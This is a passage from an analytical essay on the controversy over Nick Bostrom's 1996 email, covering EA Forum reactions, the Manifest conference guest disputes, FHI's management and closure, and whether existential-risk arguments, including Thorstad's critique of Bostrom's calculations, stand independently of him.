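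By December 2025, the EA Forum page on the affair showed 231 karma for Banu's post, 156 for Cinera's, 151 for titotal's, 14 for Krishnan's and 12 for CEA's statement. The high scores for Banu and Cinera suggest that both views had substantial support, though some voters may have been rewarding sincerity. People disliked CEA's statement for opposite reasons, so its low score doesn't show support for the email. Krishnan's post drew 67 comments and CEA's drew 155, so their low scores more likely reflect votes that cancelled out than a lack of interest. Scores also change over time, and a mirror of the Forum lists 166 for titotal's post.

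The moderators warned that many people had created accounts that week to vote and comment, and that people who feel strongly about human biodiversity sometimes brigade votes, meaning that outsiders arrive together to sway the votes on a discussion. They gave no numbers. Such outsiders would presumably have favoured Bostrom, so brigading could have raised Cinera's score but cannot explain why Banu's was higher. It also did not help Ives Parr's post *Criticizing Bostrom Stifles Honest Discussions and Encourages More Attacks*, which ended with −2 karma and no comments.

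To keep the subject from dominating the site, the moderators opened a single discussion thread and marked all other posts about it as "Personal Blog", a category that appeared on the front page only for users who had chosen to see it. The moderators had never tried this before and asked for feedback. Posts removed from the front page had fewer chances to get votes, so the karma scores partly reflect when each post went up.

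Nobody had a representative survey of what EAs believed about race and intelligence. One user offered a survey of rationalists instead, but another objected that its question about socially important genetic differences between races was so broad that someone could answer yes because of sickle-cell disease.

### The dispute over Manifest

Many of the same arguments returned over Manifest, a yearly forecasting conference that began in 2023. Manifold, which runs an online prediction market where users bet on future events, founded the conference. Manifest is not an EA event, but many EAs attend. The organisers announced in *Come to Manifest 2026!* (2026) that it would return to Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that Oliver Habryka's team runs.

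Thorstad has listed guests at each Manifest conference whom he connects with race science. In 2023 the organisers invited the political writer Richard Hanania to speak, but changed this to a book signing after protests. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly gave a talk that year. Both were special guests in 2024, when Anomaly, the geneticist and writer Razib Khan, the physicist Stephen Hsu and Brian Chau spoke. Hsu and Hanania spoke in 2025 with a blogger known as Cremieux, and Hsu, Khan and Cremieux spoke in 2026. Other records support parts of this list. The Manifest website for 2025 advertised Hanania, Cremieux and Hsu as likely guests, and Hsu's podcast, also called Manifold but unrelated to the company, includes an episode recorded at the 2026 conference, *Razib Khan at Manifest 2026* (2026).

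People disagreed about which guests belonged on a list of supporters of eugenics or human biodiversity. An attendee who complained about the 2024 events counted eight among the special guests at Manifest and a sister conference, but left out Hsu, who seemed to them only sympathetic. Another user believed Chau had come mainly to debate AI policy. Hanania says he now rejects the views he held in his twenties.

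When a speaker withdrew over Hanania, an organiser replied in Manifold's *In response to a Manifest conference speaker withdrawing* (2023) that diversity in forecasting mattered to the company and that he had not made the decision lightly. In 2024, an organiser answered the Forum post *Why so many racists at Manifest?* with a long list of guests and said the team had deliberately invited people with a wide range of expertise. On this view, organisers invite speakers because attendees will find them interesting, without endorsing everything the speakers believe. One defender thought that treating invitations as endorsements was a very bad norm, because people would then stop one another from hearing speakers they wanted to hear.

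Defenders of Manifest's invitation to Hanania again relied on decoupling, this time separating a guest's talk from the guest's other opinions. The best argument Bostrom's defenders had was about honesty, that he should not profess a belief he did not hold. It does not apply here, because an organiser can leave someone off a guest list without saying anything false. One critic pointed out that Manifest could have let Hanania buy a ticket like anyone else without billing him as a special guest.

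Forum users were again divided. The attendee's complaint received 60 karma and 246 comments, according to Longterm Wiki, a site that summarises Forum posts. One participant noticed that votes on the Manifest posts rose and fell with the time difference between Europe and the United States, and thought that European EAs were more willing to control who attends events. If that is right, the contrast Brundage drew between "normie" and "rationalist" EAs was partly a contrast between European and American EAs.

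## Whether his conduct counts against his leadership or against existential-risk research

On 4 March 2023 an anonymous Forum user called on Bostrom to step down as director of FHI, but hoped he would write more papers and books. The user credited Bostrom's 2002 paper with launching the study of existential risk, and proposed that he stay at FHI as a senior research fellow and keep his Oxford professorship. A good philosopher can be a bad director, so judging whether he should lead FHI requires different evidence from judging his ideas.

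### The call for him to step down

Much of the author's case concerned events before the apology. According to the post, Bostrom had lost five to ten administrators in a decade because he micromanaged them, and had tried to get round Oxford's bureaucracy instead of working on his relationship with the university. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, eventually stopped the institute from hiring. FHI had relied on a steady supply of recruits to replace people who burnt out or moved on. The author thought the freeze had helped end a programme for junior researchers and drive almost all of FHI's AI governance group to another organisation.

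The author thought the apology also showed poor judgement. Bostrom had apparently not asked anyone to check it, though a colleague or press officer would presumably have objected to the uncensored slur and the digression on eugenics. The author thought that Bostrom's openness to race science disqualified him as director, and that the apology had damaged FHI's relations with its university, staff, funders and collaborators. Jonas Sandbrink, the last full-time researcher in FHI's biosecurity group, had just resigned, citing the director's "upsetting behaviour and careless attitude" on social justice and "basic human decency".

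Miles Brundage, whom Bostrom had once hired and who spent two years at FHI, broadly agreed. He called the lack of vetting "pretty disqualifying" even apart from the content. He also complained that FHI neglected basic tasks such as updating its website, where the news banner was six years out of date and nobody had added a publication to the list in 2022.

Another user had thought for months that FHI was badly managed, but now saw a stronger case for Bostrom to stay. The user feared that original thinkers would never feel safe if an institute dropped its director under political pressure, and suggested that Bostrom leave or take on a strong co-director only after enough time had passed. Peter Wildeford found this overdramatic, since Bostrom could keep a prestigious research job. Wildeford understood the anonymous author to argue that FHI did useful work, that it would do more under a really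 good director, and that Bostrom was unlikely to be one. He thought the alleged mismanagement was great evidence for the last point.

Wildeford's answer works if Bostrom's management is the reason for replacing him. If the reason is other people's anger, it matters whether that anger is justified, as one commenter insisted, because otherwise any group that was angry enough could remove a director. Still, a director has to work with the university and staff he has, and persuading Forum users that the anger was unfair would not have let FHI hire anyone.

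Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the acting director of the Cambridge centre, gave the most informative defence of Bostrom, though he had publicly criticised the apology. He took no position on whether Bostrom should go. He had worked closely with Bostrom from 2011 to 2015 and described him as "visionary, and remarkably stubborn and difficult". Universities push researchers to do conventional work and please committees, and he thought nobody less stubborn could have created FHI. He also said that he had never seen or heard racist views at FHI, and would have left if he had.

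Ó hÉigeartaigh had also managed FHI's relations with the university in those years, and had regularly talked Bostrom out of ideas that would have needlessly annoyed it. He therefore suggested a co-director with real authority. His account calls for some caution because he was describing his own contribution, but it explains how FHI could get on with Oxford for more than a decade and then fall out with it under the same director.

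Oliver Habryka went further in Bostrom's defence. He judged FHI by its ideas, thought Bostrom was the main reason it produced trustworthy ones, and saw no suitable replacement. If Oxford would not give FHI enough independence, he wanted Bostrom to close it and start again elsewhere. A critic replied that most of the researchers Habryka had praised had already left, and that the paper he singled out was ten years old. Others noted that the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford centre with ties to EA, was still hiring. This suggests that Oxford had no general objection to such centres, though the institute's work was closer to ordinary academic philosophy than FHI's.

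Accounts from inside FHI conflicted. One user said that all the current and recent staff they knew wanted Bostrom to step down but felt uncomfortable saying so. Someone who was a research scholar there from 2018 to 2020 had heard nobody say this at the time and warned against relying on rumours. Both accounts may be right, since the hiring freeze began in 2020, the scholar's last year there.

### Oxford's investigation and the end of FHI

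In January 2023 Oxford told The Daily Beast that it was investigating and that it condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed. Bostrom later added an extract from the investigation's outcome, dated 10 August 2023, below his apology. In it, the investigators wrote "we do not consider you to be a racist", found his apology sincere, and welcomed his acknowledgement of the distress he had caused. The apology barely mentions other people's distress, so he had presumably told the investigators more than he told the public.

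Bostrom chose the extract, which has a gap in the middle and doesn't describe the evidence. But the investigators had dealt with him directly, as few of his critics on the Forum had, so their conclusion deserves some weight on whether he held racist views in 2023. It has no bearing on how well he ran FHI or whether publishing the apology without advice was a mistake.

FHI closed on 16 April 2024 (Ough, 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*). In a closing statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" in the faculty, which had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy". Émile Torres gave the Guardian another explanation, saying Torres understood that the email had been "the last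 straw" for the philosophy department. The political scientist Daniel Drezner quoted this explanation in April 2024.

The email cannot explain the freeze, because the faculty imposed it about two years before Torres found the email. The email could have influenced the faculty's decision about contracts. Torres understood it to be the last straw, which implies that the faculty already had other complaints. But Torres cited no document or named witness for this, and the faculty made the decision after the investigators had accepted Bostrom's apology.

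Bostrom's phrase is also incomplete, because it leaves out FHI's part in the quarrel. In its final report, quoted by Cherwell, the institute admitted that it had not invested enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. On its closing page, FHI described trying to shield researchers from ordinary academic pressures. Ough writes that they did not have to teach and, over time, felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic ways. This freedom helped them work on strange questions, but it probably also gave the faculty fewer reasons to value them. The anonymous author had predicted that the freeze would last as long as Bostrom stayed, and it lasted until FHI closed. Nobody can know whether the faculty would have lifted it under another director.

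### Whether the research stands without him

One Forum user compared attacks on Bostrom with attacks on people who warn about global warming. The user wrote that there is ample scientific evidence on warming, so nobody needs to argue from guilt by association, and that Bostrom's critics should likewise produce arguments. Before the email surfaced, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield had agreed with many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (2021), but argued that they do not apply to newer versions of longtermism.

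Neither of them set out a formal argument, but their points can be reconstructed as one:

1. Whether an argument is sound depends on its premises and its reasoning, and not on who made it.
2. The case for reducing existential risk consists of public arguments that other people have restated and can check.
3. Therefore the email does not count against that case.

Belfield gives most of the support for the claim about restatement. Torres had said that longtermism depends on total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and on counting vast numbers of simulated people. Belfield replied that Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, had also argued that existential risk matters because of virtue and obligations to the past. Even if humanity stays on Earth and lasts only as long as an average mammal species, trillions of people will still live in the future. Ord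 was Bostrom's colleague and hardly an independent judge, but readers can examine his arguments without trusting either man.

Torres, however, argues that the research itself is prejudiced. In Truthdig, Torres points to the passage on "dysgenic pressures" in the 2002 paper, where Bostrom wrote that intellectual achievement seemed to go with lower fertility "in some places". Torres sees a racial implication, because white people tended to have fewer children than other groups at the time. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg repeated the fertility claim in a 2017 chapter. One of the old papers they cited for it reported that nonwhite people had lower test scores and more children.

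That citation makes Torres's suspicion more reasonable, though scholars often cite a paper for one finding without accepting the rest. The 2002 passage does not mention race. Bostrom also played down the danger there, noting that IQ scores had risen over the previous century and that natural selection works too slowly to matter before other developments overtake it. A Forum user thought that anyone listing every existential risk should include implausible ones. The paper's main case, including its warnings about nuclear war and engineered diseases, does not depend on this entry.

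Torres has a stronger point about what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to the potential for "desirable future development". People have to decide which developments are desirable, and their prejudices can affect the answer. Torres calls longtermism "eugenics on steroids" partly because its leading writers hope for a future of enhanced "posthumans", and quotes Ord's remark that keeping humanity as it is forever "may also squander our legacy".

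Belfield replied that Ord wants a "Long Reflection", in which humanity would decide what to do with its future before changing itself much, and might decide to stay as it is. This makes the theory less dependent on Bostrom's hopes, but the participants would bring their own values. Torres's criticism applies much less to the case for preventing extinction, because a nuclear war or pandemic that killed everyone would be terrible on almost any view of what people should become.

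### Trust and who joins the field

Much of what people read about existential risk consists of estimates. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites Ord's estimate of about one in six for this century and a median of 19% from participants at a 2008 conference at FHI. Such estimates rest more on judgement than on calculation, so anyone who relies on them also relies on the people who made them. One commenter argued that Bostrom's reputation depends on understanding what humanity will need, so if people suspect him of even a hint of racism, "his thinking cannot be applied to anything".

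Bostrom's views on race don't affect whether his calculations are correct, but the email does give readers a reason for care. He wrote in it that he found a true statement more appealing the more repugnant it was, and a person with that taste might accept shocking conclusions too easily. Belfield, who admired him, had separately noticed that Bostrom was perhaps too fond of contrarian framing in his early work. A sensible response is to check Bostrom's estimates against other people's and give less weight to those that only he supports.

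Bostrom's defenders cannot treat his character as entirely irrelevant either. Habryka valued FHI because he believed its researchers wanted the right answer, whereas he suspected other organisations of promoting an ideology or seeking influence. By that reasoning, evidence of bad motives would be a reason to trust FHI's work less.

The user who first linked to the apology on the Forum, like other EAs, feared for their professional reputation. They also thought newcomers might wonder whether EA was a community for "people like them" and whether it could protect a future for all of humanity. Sandbrink's resignation shows that the fear about reputations was realistic, since FHI lost a biosecurity researcher over its director's conduct. Such conduct doesn't make an asteroid impact or a pandemic less dangerous, but it can reduce the number of people working to prevent one.

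Who works in a field can also affect what it gets right. In a 2021 comment on Belfield's post, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that a community drawn overwhelmingly from one background would probably miss important values and lack legitimacy when it tried to carry out its plans. This is a reason to recruit more widely and to be less confident about conclusions that only a narrow group has examined.

Drezner, who teaches a course on existential risk at the Fletcher School, drew a similar lesson as an outsider. He considered extreme forms of longtermism absurd and said that Torres's account of Bostrom "all sounds horrible". Yet he wanted philanthropic foundations to spend more on existential-risk research, because otherwise scholars in the field would depend on a few billionaires and hesitate to contradict them.

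### A critic who did not need the email

Thorstad had condemned the email within days, but his main objections to the value of reducing existential risk would be just as strong if Bostrom had never written it. One of them concerns a calculation Bostrom made. If humanity stayed on Earth with a population of one billion for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ people would live in the future. Bostrom inferred that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth an average of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives.

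Thorstad accepts the multiplication but argues that the reduction must apply to the total risk over a billion years, because the calculation assumes that humanity gets all of that time if it escapes catastrophe. If the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving all ten million centuries is (1 − *r*) raised to the power of ten million. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, *r* has to be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. The seemingly tiny reduction therefore requires an enormous cut in the risk per century, and people today have little control over most of those centuries.

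If the risk instead stays at 20% a century, humanity will survive only about four more centuries on average, and preventing one disaster leaves it exposed to the next. Thorstad applied this reasoning to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's earlier estimate of what $250 billion spent on preventing biological catastrophes would achieve. Their lowest estimate of the cost was 12.5 cents for each year of life saved. Thorstad's correction raises that to $50, and the lowest estimate from another of their models from $18 to about $7,100. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

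On the podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad said he wants people to spend more time and money on pressing problems that affect the world today. Longtermists who dislike that aim, or his hostility to Bostrom, can still check his arithmetic, as he checked Bostrom's.

The replies concentrate on Thorstad's assumption that existential risk will stay high. Many longtermists believe in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. Thorstad considers this unlikely. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, answered that even a 1% chance of an extremely valuable future makes the expected value very high, unless an equally large possible harm cancels it out. On this argument, even someone who is 99% sure of a model that gives low stakes cannot use it to rule out high stakes.

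The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) quantified a similar reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever make the risk almost zero, and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy it first, preventing a catastrophe now is worth a hundredth of what it would be if survival were guaranteed. Applied to Bostrom's example, the value of a 10⁻⁸ reduction in this century's risk alone would fall from a hundred million lives to one million.

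In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad objected that his critics had assigned a substantial probability to a strong and initially implausible claim without offering much new evidence for it. Chappell protested that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that people can reasonably start from different probabilities.

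Chappell is right that Thorstad cannot show the stakes to be low merely by showing that a time of perils is improbable. But Chappell's reply depends mostly on his two figures of 10%, and someone who put each at one in a million would reach a very different answer. The disagreement is therefore about how likely humanity is ever to become almost permanently safe, and Bostrom's 1996 email does not help to estimate that.
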